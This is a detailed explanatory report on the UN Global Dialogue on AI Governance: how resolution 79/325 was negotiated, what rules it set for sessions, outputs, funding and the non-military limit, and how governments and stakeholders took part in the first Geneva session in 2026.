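# The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance: Design and Early Operation

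## What is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance?

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance ("the Dialogue") is a yearly United Nations meeting about the laws, standards and institutions through which governments and others steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. It lasts up to two days, alternates between Geneva and New York, and is open to all 193 UN member states. Companies, researchers, civil society groups, technical bodies and international organisations, which the UN calls "stakeholders", also take part. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created the Dialogue on 26 August 2025. The first session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and the second will be in New York on 3–4 May 2027.

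The Dialogue's founding text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), known as resolution 79/325. "Modalities" is the UN's term for the rules on who takes part in a process, when and where it takes place, its format and its output. The resolution also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Panel"), 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity and present a report at the Dialogue each year. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics of each session and write a summary afterwards.

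### Purpose and topics

In paragraph 4 of the resolution, the Assembly defines the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The same sentence gives the discussion two aims. One is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals on poverty, health, education and other matters that the Assembly agreed in 2015. The other is to close "the digital divides between and within countries". Seven topics follow, which in plain words are:

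1. how to develop AI systems that are safe, secure and trustworthy;
2. how developing countries can get the skills, applications and high-performance computing they lack (the UN calls this capacity-building);
3. what AI does to societies, economies, ethics, cultures and languages, along with its technical implications;
4. how different national approaches to AI governance can work together without being identical, which specialists call interoperability;
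5. how to respect, protect and promote human rights where AI is in use;
6. how to keep AI systems transparent, accountable and under robust human oversight, in line with international law;
7. how to develop open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The word "including" precedes this list, so the seven topics are examples and the Co-Chairs can add others. The Assembly set one firm limit. The preamble restricts the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, so autonomous weapons and other military systems are off the agenda.

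The Dialogue's stated purpose is development, and safety is one of its seven topics. The resolution does not mention large cyberattacks, help in making biological weapons, or loss of human control, which are the severe harms people associate with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). Delegations can raise these harms under the first or sixth topic, but the resolution does not require the Co-Chairs to make time for them. For the Geneva session, the Co-Chairs grouped the seven topics into four thematic clusters, and the outline the United Nations published beforehand placed safe and trustworthy AI in the same cluster as interoperability.

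### What a General Assembly resolution can and cannot do

The General Assembly can make recommendations to governments, according to the United Nations' official guide *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, but it cannot legislate for them. It has firmer powers over the UN itself. It approves the budget and, under Article 22 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, may set up whatever subsidiary organs it needs for its work. Most questions require a simple majority, and a few important ones require two thirds. In practice, member states negotiate most resolutions informally and then adopt them without a vote, which the UN calls consensus.

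The Institut de Droit International's *Resolutions of the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1987) presents the conclusions of a commission of international lawyers on the legal effect of these texts. The commission began from the premise that the Charter gives the Assembly no power to enact rules that bind states in their relations with one another, but it described several ways in which a resolution can still affect the law. If states act on principles the Assembly has proclaimed, their practice can help form customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do in the belief that they are obliged to do it. The Assembly may also outline a future treaty, although the outline does not bind states in the negotiations. A resolution does bind states that have agreed in a treaty to accept it as binding. In the commission's view, consensus adds to a resolution's authority, while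 a large or weighty group of opponents and abstainers weakens it.

By this measure, Resolution 79/325 mostly concerns the UN's internal administration. It immediately created two new UN bodies, gave the Secretary-General instructions, and set the venues for the first two sessions. It only "encourages" states, companies and foundations to pay for developing countries' participation, and UN agencies to take the work of the Panel and the Dialogue into consideration. It sets no rules for how states should regulate AI or how companies should test it, and a government could ignore everything said in Geneva without breaching the resolution.

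The commission's routes into law therefore barely apply so far, because each requires a principle or rule that states could follow or write into a treaty. Consensus gave the Dialogue standing as a meeting place, but any standards of conduct would have to come from a later text. The nearest candidate is the set of "common understandings" on priority areas for AI governance that states are to agree through consultations led by the 2027 Co-Chairs. These too would not be binding unless states put them into a treaty.

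### From the Global Digital Compact to the resolution

Governments committed to the Dialogue about a year before they created it. On 22 September 2024, at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the relevant passages. In paragraph 56, governments undertook to establish the Panel and initiate the Dialogue. Paragraph 55 contains, almost word for word, what later became the sixth of the Dialogue's seven topics, on transparency, accountability and human oversight. Under the Compact, the Dialogue would involve stakeholders and meet in the margins of existing UN conferences, but most other details were left to negotiation. Costa Rica and Spain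 led the talks in New York. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global* (2025) reports that they circulated a paper outlining the main elements on 28 February 2025 and a first full draft on 19 March, followed by four revisions between 15 May and 17 July. The General Assembly adopted the final text on 26 August. According to the UN's press record of that meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark welcomed the consensus on behalf of the European Union, and Iraq, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, described the text as a foundation to build on.

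### Why a universal forum, and where the figure of 118 countries comes from

Governments already had places to discuss AI, but none included every country. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists the Hiroshima AI Process of the G7 (a group of large advanced economies), the work of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, notes that each such arrangement decides its own membership and so gives outsiders no standing. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN and one of the Dialogue's first two Co-Chairs, gave a second reason for the Dialogue in an article by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). He described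 AI governance as very fragmented, with no place where the separate discussions meet, and hoped for a "Dialogue of the dialogues". The Center on International Cooperation also acknowledges a drawback of including every country, which is that the more countries must agree, the greater the pull towards the lowest common denominator.

The best-known number in this argument is that 118 countries had no part in the main international initiatives on AI governance. It originates in the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group that the UN formed in October 2023. The group took seven initiatives from outside the UN:

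- the OECD's AI principles (2019);
- the G20's AI principles (2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI summit (2023);
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration from the second (2024).

It then counted how many of the seven each UN member had endorsed or joined. Membership of the European Union or the African Union did not count by itself. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were in all seven, and 118 of the 193 members (61%) were in none. Participation differed sharply between the UN's regional groups.

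| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

The Advisory Body noted in a slide deck, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, that nine of the 118 countries rank among the top 60 AI nations, so the group included some countries with an AI sector.

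The figure is sound for what it measures, but it depends heavily on which texts were chosen. The Advisory Body left out regional initiatives, the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. Including the Assembly's resolutions would have brought the 118 close to zero, since every member state has a vote there. One of the seven texts is a G7 statement, so countries outside the G7 were unlikely to be counted in all seven. The count also stops in mid-2024, before China and other founding members launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Schoemaker mentions, in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members. It is fair to conclude that in 2024 most developing countries were absent from the selective groups where much of the early drafting on AI took place, but not that 118 countries had no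 voice on AI anywhere.

As a remedy, the Advisory Body proposed a UN policy dialogue somewhat bolder than the one the Assembly created. It called for two meetings a year, and suggested that one could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. It also wanted governments to voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded what their agencies could handle. The Assembly settled on one meeting a year, and the resolution does not mention incidents. That omission is a real loss for anyone who wants frontier risk on the UN's agenda, because incident-sharing would have given states a concrete reason to discuss failures of advanced systems.

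### A similar name: the ITU's AI Governance Dialogue

Searches for the Dialogue often turn up a different event, the "AI Governance Dialogue" that the ITU held in Geneva on 10 July 2025 during AI for Good, its annual summit on uses of AI. Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025) records that it was the second in a yearly series. It took place nearly seven weeks before the General Assembly created the UN Dialogue.

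The UN Dialogue and the ITU's event are easy to confuse because both have met in Geneva in July, alongside the same summit, and both end with a summary by two co-chairs. The ITU also belongs to the joint secretariat that supports the UN Dialogue, as the United Nations (2026) announced before the first session. But the ITU organised the 2025 event with 53 UN entities, while the UN Dialogue is based on a decision of all member states. The co-chairs of the 2025 event were a telecommunications regulator from the United Arab Emirates and France's special envoy for AI. The President of the General Assembly appoints the UN Dialogue's Co-Chairs, who so far have all been ambassadors to the UN.

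The texts also differ. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) sets out ten points, including one on governing computing resources and large foundation models, with risk assessments for powerful systems. That point is closer to frontier AI than any of the Assembly's seven topics, but the statement expresses the vision of two co-chairs and commits no government. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) treats the two processes as separate and offers the ten points as a possible input to the UN Dialogue.

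### Timeline

- 19 September 2024: the Advisory Body publishes its final report and recommends a UN policy dialogue on AI.
- 22 September 2024: world leaders adopt the Global Digital Compact and commit to starting the Dialogue and the Panel.
- 19 March 2025: Costa Rica and Spain circulate the first full draft of the resolution.
- 26 August 2025: the General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 by consensus.
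- 25 September 2025: the President of the General Assembly chairs a launch meeting in New York, which Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025) describes.
- 6–7 July 2026: the first session meets in Geneva, with delegations from 163 countries according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.
- 8 September 2026: the first Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, release their summary.
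- 16 October 2026: the President of the General Assembly appoints the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea as Co-Chairs for 2027.
- 3–4 May 2027: the second session is due in New York.
- September 2027: the General Assembly's 82nd session opens. During it, member states are to hold the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, where they may decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue; the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates the review to that month.

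## What rules did the General Assembly set in 2025?

The Assembly set out the Dialogue's working rules in nine short paragraphs of resolution 79/325. Governments had argued over them for eight months, and the drafts show which rules they cared about. UN diplomats call the first full draft, dated 19 March 2025, the "zero draft". Four revisions followed, labeled rev1 (15 May), rev2 (4 June), rev3 (24 June) and rev4 (17 July).

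### Who led the talks and what divided governments

In November 2024 Philémon Yang of Cameroon, then President of the General Assembly, asked two ambassadors to lead the talks, according to Spain's Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). These "co-facilitators", as the UN called them, were Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain. They met governments three times between January and mid-March 2025 before issuing a full draft. The timetable in eTrade for all's *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) gave companies, academics and civil society groups two weeks in February to submit comments, and one three-hour meeting. Only governments negotiated the drafts, though outside groups continued to comment.

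The main dispute was whether governments should negotiate at the Dialogue or simply talk there, along with everyone else. The Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of developing countries, wanted governments to negotiate results. In the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), delivered on 19 February, Iraq asked for a Dialogue that would lead to policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. The bloc proposed one track for governments to discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, and another for academia, industry and civil society to discuss technical and ethical questions. The co-facilitators softened this to "connected" tracks in their outline of 28 February, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). On 14 March the G77 rejected the word "connected", arguing that governments should lead on policy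 and others should supply expertise.

Business and civil society groups argued the opposite. In its paragraph-by-paragraph response to the zero draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) warned against separate tracks. It also supported non-binding outcomes, so that participants could exchange experience without negotiating wording. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital similarly asked states to avoid purely state-negotiated outcomes for the Dialogue.

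The final text dropped the two tracks. It refers to "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", the Global Digital Compact's phrase, which ICC had asked for. It kept agreement among governments only in paragraph 8, on the common understandings due in 2027.

The talks nearly failed in June. Global Partners Digital reported on 17 June that the G77 was refusing to support rev2 and wanted more help for developing countries with AI policy and law. Rev3 appeared a week later with much more on that subject. Rev2's list of topics had covered it only with the words "capacity gaps". Rev3 expanded this into a clause on skills, applications and high-performance computing, and the co-facilitators added a paragraph on how UN agencies should help. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) also lists open-source software, open data and open models among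 the additions. These concessions probably secured the G77's support.

One of these provisions became weaker again within a month. Under rev3, the Assembly would have decided that the work of the Panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute" with UN agencies to capacity-building. In rev4 and the final text, the Assembly "stresses" that the work "will contribute" and "encourages" the agencies to take it into consideration. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), from a civil-society project that followed the talks, treats the change from "shall" to "will" as a strengthening. That is hard to accept because the same revision replaced the Assembly's decision with encouragement.

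### Length, timing and place

Paragraph 5 limits each session to two days, alternates the sessions between Geneva and New York, and places each one "in the margins of" existing UN conferences. In UN usage, that phrase means alongside another meeting, usually in the same city and the same week.

The zero draft contained no limit on length. The two-day limit appeared by rev2 and stayed. A UN working day normally consists of two three-hour meetings, so two days give twelve hours in one room. If all 193 member states spoke for three minutes each, they would use more than nine and a half hours, leaving less than two and a half for companies, scientists and campaigners. The Co-Chairs can run discussions in parallel, but then a delegation of one or two people has to miss some of them.

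The starting date also slipped. Under the zero draft, the first Dialogue would have met in New York in September 2025 and the second in Geneva in 2026. By rev2, the first session had moved to 2026, leaving only a "side event" in September 2025. In rev4 the side event became an "informal meeting". Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called the wait until 2026 an eternity in AI timelines. But the September 2025 date was never very practical, because the Assembly adopted the resolution only four weeks beforehand and there was no Panel yet to produce a report.

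In March, the G77 argued that a yearly Dialogue should not change location each year, because this would make it harder for developing countries to take part effectively. The co-facilitators nevertheless included alternation between the two cities in rev1. They removed it from rev2, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted, and restored it in rev3.

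The G77's worry was reasonable. Many governments have separate teams of diplomats in Geneva and New York, and a small mission may have nobody who works mainly on AI. Unless someone pays for travel, people who attend in one city may have to brief colleagues in the other and start again the next year. But alternation also gives each group of officials a session in its own city, since the ITU and the UN's human rights office are in Geneva and the General Assembly negotiates in New York.

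There was less room to dispute holding sessions alongside other meetings, because world leaders had already agreed to it in the Compact. The elements paper went further and referred to "combining existing meetings and fora". The G77 strongly rejected this because it did not want the Dialogue reduced to a coordination mechanism for other UN work on AI. The co-facilitators dropped the idea of combining meetings but kept the provision for holding sessions alongside them.

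The Assembly itself chose the host events for the first two sessions: the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026 and, for 2027, a UN forum in New York on how science, technology and innovation can support the Sustainable Development Goals. Meeting alongside another event saves money, since many delegates have already paid to be in town and the organisers can share rooms and security. But it also ties the Dialogue to the host event's schedule and draws people who came for that event. Both host events concern the uses of technology, especially for development, so officials who work on those subjects will find it easy to attend, while regulators and safety specialists need a separate reason to travel.

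The Assembly chose host events only for 2026 and 2027. The zero draft had also invited governments to offer to host future sessions, but rev2 no longer included the invitation. Without it, the Dialogue cannot follow the model of the AI summits, where a single government funds the event, invites the leaders and shapes the agenda. This prevents any country from controlling the Dialogue as a host, but it also leaves none with a host's incentive to make a session succeed.

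### The three parts of a session

Every session must include a plenary meeting of all participants, a presentation of the Panel's annual report and thematic discussions. The plenary is "multi-stakeholder" and includes a "high-level governmental segment", which in UN practice usually means speeches by ministers or other senior figures. The zero draft had included participation by heads of state and government. Because the final text omits that phrase, governments can choose whom to send without appearing to slight the UN.

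In rev1 of the draft resolution, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the word "multi-stakeholder" described the thematic discussions. In rev2 and every later version, it describes the plenary, and the thematic discussions have no label. Global Partners Digital concluded that rev2 had cut the role of stakeholders to a single plenary segment. This is the most restrictive reading the text allows. Paragraph 4 involves "all relevant stakeholders" in the whole Dialogue, and nothing in paragraph 5 excludes them from the thematic discussions. But nothing guarantees them a place on a thematic panel either, so their role there depends on the Co-Chairs.

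The Dialogue's stated task also became more modest. Under the zero draft, the Dialogue "shall facilitate international cooperation" on AI governance. From rev2 onwards, it is a platform "to discuss international cooperation". The organisers can satisfy the new wording by holding the meeting, whereas critics could have used the older wording to ask each year what cooperation the Dialogue had produced.

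### The Co-Chairs and their summary

Under paragraph 7, the President of the General Assembly chooses two Co-Chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. This pairing was in the zero draft, and every later version kept it. The Co-Chairs have considerable power because they control the topics and the summary, and the resolution does not require them to consult anyone about the topics or get anyone's approval for the summary.

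The rev1 draft required the Co-Chairs to write the summary in consultation with member states and stakeholders, which would probably have made it effectively a negotiated text. The requirement was gone by rev2. The Co-Chairs can therefore report disagreements frankly and include ideas that only a few delegations supported, and no government can veto a sentence. For the same reason, no government is committed to anything in the summary.

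The final text dropped two useful duties along with the consultation. The zero draft required the UN to issue the summary in all six official languages, and the Co-Chairs to pass participants' suggestions to the heads of the Panel. ICC had welcomed both. Translation costs money, which may explain why the first duty was dropped as the wording on resources tightened. The second would have cost almost nothing. Without it, a delegation that wants the Panel to study a particular question has no assured way to get its request to the experts. The final text also sets no deadline for the summary.

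Continuity is the weak point of these rules, because each pair of Co-Chairs serves for one session. Rev1 would have addressed this with a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the General Assembly in which governments would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and decide when and where to hold the next Dialogue. The co-facilitators removed it in rev2. A standing body would have cost more and given governments tighter control over the experts, so anyone who valued the Panel's independence had good reason to oppose it. But without it, no group of states is responsible for following up one session before the next, and the new Co-Chairs can drop a topic in New York that was important in Geneva.

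### What should come out of it

Governments changed their minds about the Dialogue's output more often than about any other rule. Every version from the zero draft onwards included a summary by the Co-Chairs, but the versions differed on what else, if anything, governments should agree on.

| Version | Date (2025) | Result planned in addition to the Co-Chairs' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper | 28 February | "Non-binding outputs", with no form specified |
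| Zero draft | 19 March | None |
| Rev1 | 15 May | A declaration on AI governance, for adoption by the General Assembly |
| Rev2 | 4 June | "A substantive chapter on AI governance" within the review of the Compact |
| Rev3 | 24 June | A separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, before the review |
| Rev4 | 17 July | A negotiated declaration, which stakeholders could endorse |
| Final text | 26 August | "Common understandings", with no form specified |

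Rev3, which proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, came closest to what the G77 had asked for. The resolution would not have been binding, but every government would have had to take a position on each line. CADE observed that the idea was contentious, and the co-facilitators fell back on a declaration in rev4.

Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández hoped rev4 would be the final version. On 17 July, in a letter to all missions, they placed it under a "silence procedure", meaning it would go forward unless a government objected before 1 p.m. the next day (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). The next version, which the UN dates to 18 August, had a different paragraph 8, so presumably at least one government objected.

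| Point | Rev4, 17 July | Final text, 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| What governments do | "hold intergovernmental negotiations" | "hold intergovernmental consultations" |
| What they aim at | "to elaborate a declaration reflecting common understandings" | "to agree on common understandings" |
| Who leads | The co-facilitators of the Compact review | The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue |
| Role of stakeholders | "open to the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders" | "taking into account" their contributions |

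In a UN negotiation, delegates go through a text line by line. Consultations can be much looser and may end with the chairs' own account of where governments stand. The final text also drops the declaration and no longer commits to a particular kind of document. It keeps the verb "agree", so a paper by the Co-Chairs that no government had accepted would not meet the rule.

Stakeholders also lost the option of adding their names to the declaration. Under rev4, AI companies and research institutes could have done so, as companies have with voluntary commitments elsewhere, but under the final text they can only submit their views. This was a significant loss for anyone who hopes the Dialogue will influence the companies that build AI, though few people seem to have remarked on it at the time.

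### The secretariat and the money

The zero draft would have required the Secretary-General to "operationalize a Secretariat" and draw on the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In rev2, the co-facilitators deleted the names of these bodies and added "within existing resources and mandate". The Assembly kept that limit, and paragraph 10 of the final text asks the Secretary-General only to facilitate "appropriate Secretariat support".

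The deletion made little difference to who does the work. At the Geneva session in July 2026, Uruguay, in the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), thanked a joint secretariat led by UNESCO and the ITU, with support from the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Secretary-General's office. All three of the original bodies were involved again, but with no promise of funding for the work.

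Minutes before the adoption, an official of the UN Secretariat estimated the costs at $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026, according to the automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025). The estimate covered only some of the new activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. It excluded travel and daily allowances, which the UN expected donors to pay for. The official could not estimate the cost of the meetings because nobody had yet settled their exact format. Britain told the Assembly that it regretted this lack of clarity and wanted costs contained.

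The phrase "existing resources" applies to secretariat support and does not rule out funding, and the official also warned that the Secretariat might request an additional appropriation for 2026. But it was a bad time to ask. IISD (the International Institute for Sustainable Development) reported that the Secretary-General had asked for $8.5 million for 2025 to begin carrying out the Pact for the Future, and governments gave $2.9 million. It also reported that he proposed cutting the UN's regular budget for 2026 by 15.1%, to $3.238 billion. Staff organise the Dialogue alongside other duties, in offices that are shrinking. They can manage a two-day meeting this way, but without dedicated staff it is much harder to do research before a session or check afterwards whether governments did what they said they would.

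Paragraph 11 leaves the remaining costs to donors, including travel for people from developing countries. The zero draft already relied on voluntary contributions, and by rev2 the text explicitly mentioned travel support. Rev3 added a requirement that contributions be "made public in the interest of full transparency". The G77 had asked in March for full transparency about funding, so this was one of its clearer successes.

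It did not get a guaranteed sum. At the adoption, Iran regretted that the text contained no dedicated fellowships for developing countries. In April 2026, three months before the Geneva session, the G77 was still stressing the importance of travel support. The Assembly created the Dialogue largely for countries that had no seat elsewhere, but it left their attendance dependent on donations. A finance ministry in a poor country cannot plan around a donation that may not come, and a delegation that learns in June whether it can travel in July has little time to prepare.

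AI companies may be among the donors, since the Assembly encourages gifts from "the private sector". Mishra and Manger worried that technology firms could turn such funding into political influence, and they called for clear vetting of outside money. The resolution requires donation figures to be published, but it doesn't specify who must publish them or when, and it neither requires vetting nor caps gifts. If the figures are published in time, journalists and delegations can use them to spot conflicts of interest, but an AI developer could still pay for a large part of a session on regulating AI developers.

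### The limit to non-military AI

The restriction to civilian AI became stricter with each draft from June onwards. In rev2, the co-facilitators mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. In rev3, they applied the restriction to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" non-military AI. In rev4, they extended it to the work of the new bodies, and the Assembly adopted that version almost unchanged. The adopted text limits the Panel and the Dialogue to civilian matters and bars them from taking up AI "for military purposes".

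The clause is in the resolution's preamble, where the Assembly normally gives background and reasons, and is not repeated in the numbered paragraphs, which contain its decisions. A legal argument that the clause therefore carries less weight would not get far in a forum that runs on consensus, because any delegation can point to the clause and object. Russia did so on the day of the adoption, insisting that the activities be strictly limited to the non-military domain. It said governments already discuss military AI elsewhere, chiefly in the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and in the UN Disarmament Commission.

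The clause is hardest to apply to dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. Global Partners Digital feared that it would exclude many of them, including some with clear consequences for human rights. That fear is somewhat broader than the final wording supports, because the exclusion depends on the purpose for which someone uses AI, not on what a system could do. On a natural reading, a general-purpose model stays within the Dialogue's scope even if an army also buys it. A criminal gang's cyberattack with such a model would also be in scope, but the same attack by a military cyber unit would not.

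The clause limiting the Dialogue to non-military AI made it easier for military powers to join the consensus, and it keeps out a dispute that has gone on for years in other forums. But the limit is difficult to maintain in a debate. Delegates have to discuss the security of powerful AI without addressing military demand for it, which is one reason governments are reluctant to accept limits or share information.

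### Adoption, and who sponsored the resolution

The General Assembly adopted the draft without a vote on 26 August 2025, after its President asked whether it wished to do so and nobody objected. Governments then explained their positions, which showed that several had accepted less than the consensus suggested.

Argentina dissociated itself from the entire resolution, as it had from the Pact for the Future, which means it let the text pass but put on record that it did not accept it. The United States, which hosts many of the leading AI companies, dissociated itself from the reference to the Sustainable Development Goals in paragraph 4 and the references to gender in the paragraphs on the Panel. It also objected to the common understandings in paragraph 8, even in that paragraph's weakest version. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate called intergovernmental consultations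 on them unnecessary and inconsistent with a place for "open and frank discussions".

Iran made the opposite complaint. It had wanted a negotiated outcome every two years and a plenary body through which governments could engage with the Panel, and it thought stakeholders should play only a supporting role. The G77 as a whole joined the consensus but recalled that it had pressed for "a clear outcome for the dialogue". Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said that the talks had been tougher than expected and that the EU was not entirely satisfied with the text. China welcomed the two new bodies and mentioned its own proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

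These statements do not change the rules, but they suggest how governments will read them, particularly paragraph 8, on which the United States and Iran put opposite interpretations on record on the first day.

*The UN Reaches AI Consensus*, an article from the Berlin think tank Global Solutions Initiative, wrongly says that the United States sponsored resolution 79/325 with 123 countries as co-sponsors. The UN's record of the draft, document A/79/L.118, shows that the President of the General Assembly submitted it, which is common practice when two ambassadors have negotiated a text on behalf of the whole membership. The American statement would also have been odd coming from a sponsor. The error probably comes from confusion with resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which the United States led and more than 120 countries co-sponsored. The two are easy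 to confuse because the preamble of resolution 79/325 cites the earlier text. Mishra, who works for the same think tank, and Manger left the claim out of their fuller article on the subject.

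## Who takes part, and on what terms?

Resolution 79/325 opens the Dialogue to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", but it does not explain how either can register or get a turn to speak. The Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, worked out these arrangements with the joint secretariat, but only for the first session, in Geneva. The UN sets the format and registration rules again for each session, so the organisers in New York may change any of them.

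### Getting in

Any organisation could apply to attend in Geneva, but private individuals could not. Under the rules on the United Nations registration site, everyone had to upload a passport or identity card. Governments also had to submit a note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter, naming their delegation. A company, university or NGO had to submit a letter on its own letterhead, from its head or the relevant department, nominating its representative. Registration closed on 25 June. The organisers reviewed every request, and the site listed no criteria for refusal.

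Participants could register without proof of consultative status, the standing accreditation that the UN grants to NGOs and requires at many of its meetings. This helped small groups that had never obtained it and companies, which are not eligible. Attending the AI for Good summit, held in the same building from 7 July, required a separate registration.

For people from poorer countries, the cost of the trip was a bigger obstacle than the paperwork. The secretariat and the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund ran a worldwide call for travel support, and donors paid for the people selected. The United Nations' *FAQ* lists four donors: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations (the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation) and the foreign ministry of Slovakia. No AI company is on the list, so the fear that technology firms would buy influence this way has not come true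 so far. But the list omits the sums given and the number of travellers, so it provides only a limited form of the transparency that the G77 won in the negotiations.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship* paid for one group of travellers' flights, airport transfers and up to three nights in Geneva, and the foundation helped with registration. Candidates had to live in a country that receives development aid and apply to both the UN's call and the foundation. In return, fellows were to write a short statement on the issues they wanted the Dialogue to address and post about their experience on social media. The foundation told applicants that it hoped to advance issues "of core relevance to the global green movement". That is a legitimate aim for a donor, but it means a donor's interests can influence which campaigners from developing countries get to attend.

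### Getting to speak

Governments signed up in advance for a place on the speakers' list, a process the UN calls inscription. *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the first day, records a limit of three minutes for an ordinary delegation and five for heads of state and government, their deputies and anyone speaking for a group of countries. The microphone switched off automatically when the time ran out.

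The United Nations timetable set aside 120 minutes on the first day and 90 on the second for speeches in the government plenary. At three minutes each, with no time between speakers, that is room for 70 speeches. Delegations came from 163 countries, so at most 43% of them could speak. Hearing them all would have taken a little over eight hours.

The actual limit on the number of speakers was lower because the first eleven in the transcript could each take five minutes. All eleven were presidents, prime ministers, their deputies or representatives of groups. If they had used their full time, 155 minutes would have remained, enough for 51 more speakers, or 62 in total. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records that on the second day the Co-Chairs continued the list from where they had stopped.

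Group statements made up for some of this. Uruguay spoke for the G77, which has more than 130 members, but had only five minutes. The transcript breaks off in the middle of its fourth and last point, so it seems to have run over. The G77 put the full text of the statement online.

The Co-Chairs originally planned even less time for government speeches. Their spring proposal, the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, set aside 150 minutes for them, and three hours at the end of the second day for governments and stakeholders to talk together. The final timetable added an hour of speeches and cut the closing exchange to 90 minutes. Ministers who travel to Geneva expect to give a speech, and making room for them leaves less time for other sessions. The Co-Chairs did, however, lengthen the second day's thematic discussions, in which stakeholders also take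 part, from two hours to three.

Under the draft note, stakeholders could "follow" the government speeches, meaning they could listen. Their own plenary lasted 60 minutes and had no open speakers' list. The organisers invited the speakers, and the United Nations programme listed six:

- Nigeria's minister for the digital economy;
- the rector of the United Nations University;
- the head of Amini AI, a data company;
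- the head of Humane Intelligence, a group that tests AI systems;
- a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- the head of the US Council for International Business.

Only four of the six came from outside governments and the UN, and they shared the hour on behalf of more than 1,000 organisations.

For the launch meeting in New York ten months earlier, the United Nations' *Concept Note High level Multi Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue* (2025) called for non-governmental speakers to appear at regular intervals among the member states, on the same list. A minister waiting to speak would have had to hear from a company or a campaign group, whereas in Geneva a minister could speak and leave without hearing one. The first session was a step backwards in this respect, and the organisers in New York could reverse it without spending anything.

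Stakeholders had a better chance to take part in the four thematic discussions. Each began with a panel, and then governments and stakeholders that had signed up beforehand could speak. A government representative and a stakeholder co-chaired each discussion, so only four stakeholders could hold this role, the most influential open to them in Geneva. To apply, governments had to nominate a head of state, a minister or another high-level figure, and organisations had to nominate someone senior. The United Nations extended the deadline to 28 May. According to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, the co-chairs' duties included helping to design the discussion and keeping participation balanced. On the first day, Gabon's digital minister co-chaired with a co-founder of Yellow.ai, a company that makes AI agents for businesses, and Trinidad and Tobago's AI minister co-chaired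 with the director of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats.

Organisations could also apply to hold side events. The UN counted 59, with about 100 additional speakers, and several took place only on Zoom. Anyone could watch the main sessions on the UN's web channel.

### The consultations before Geneva

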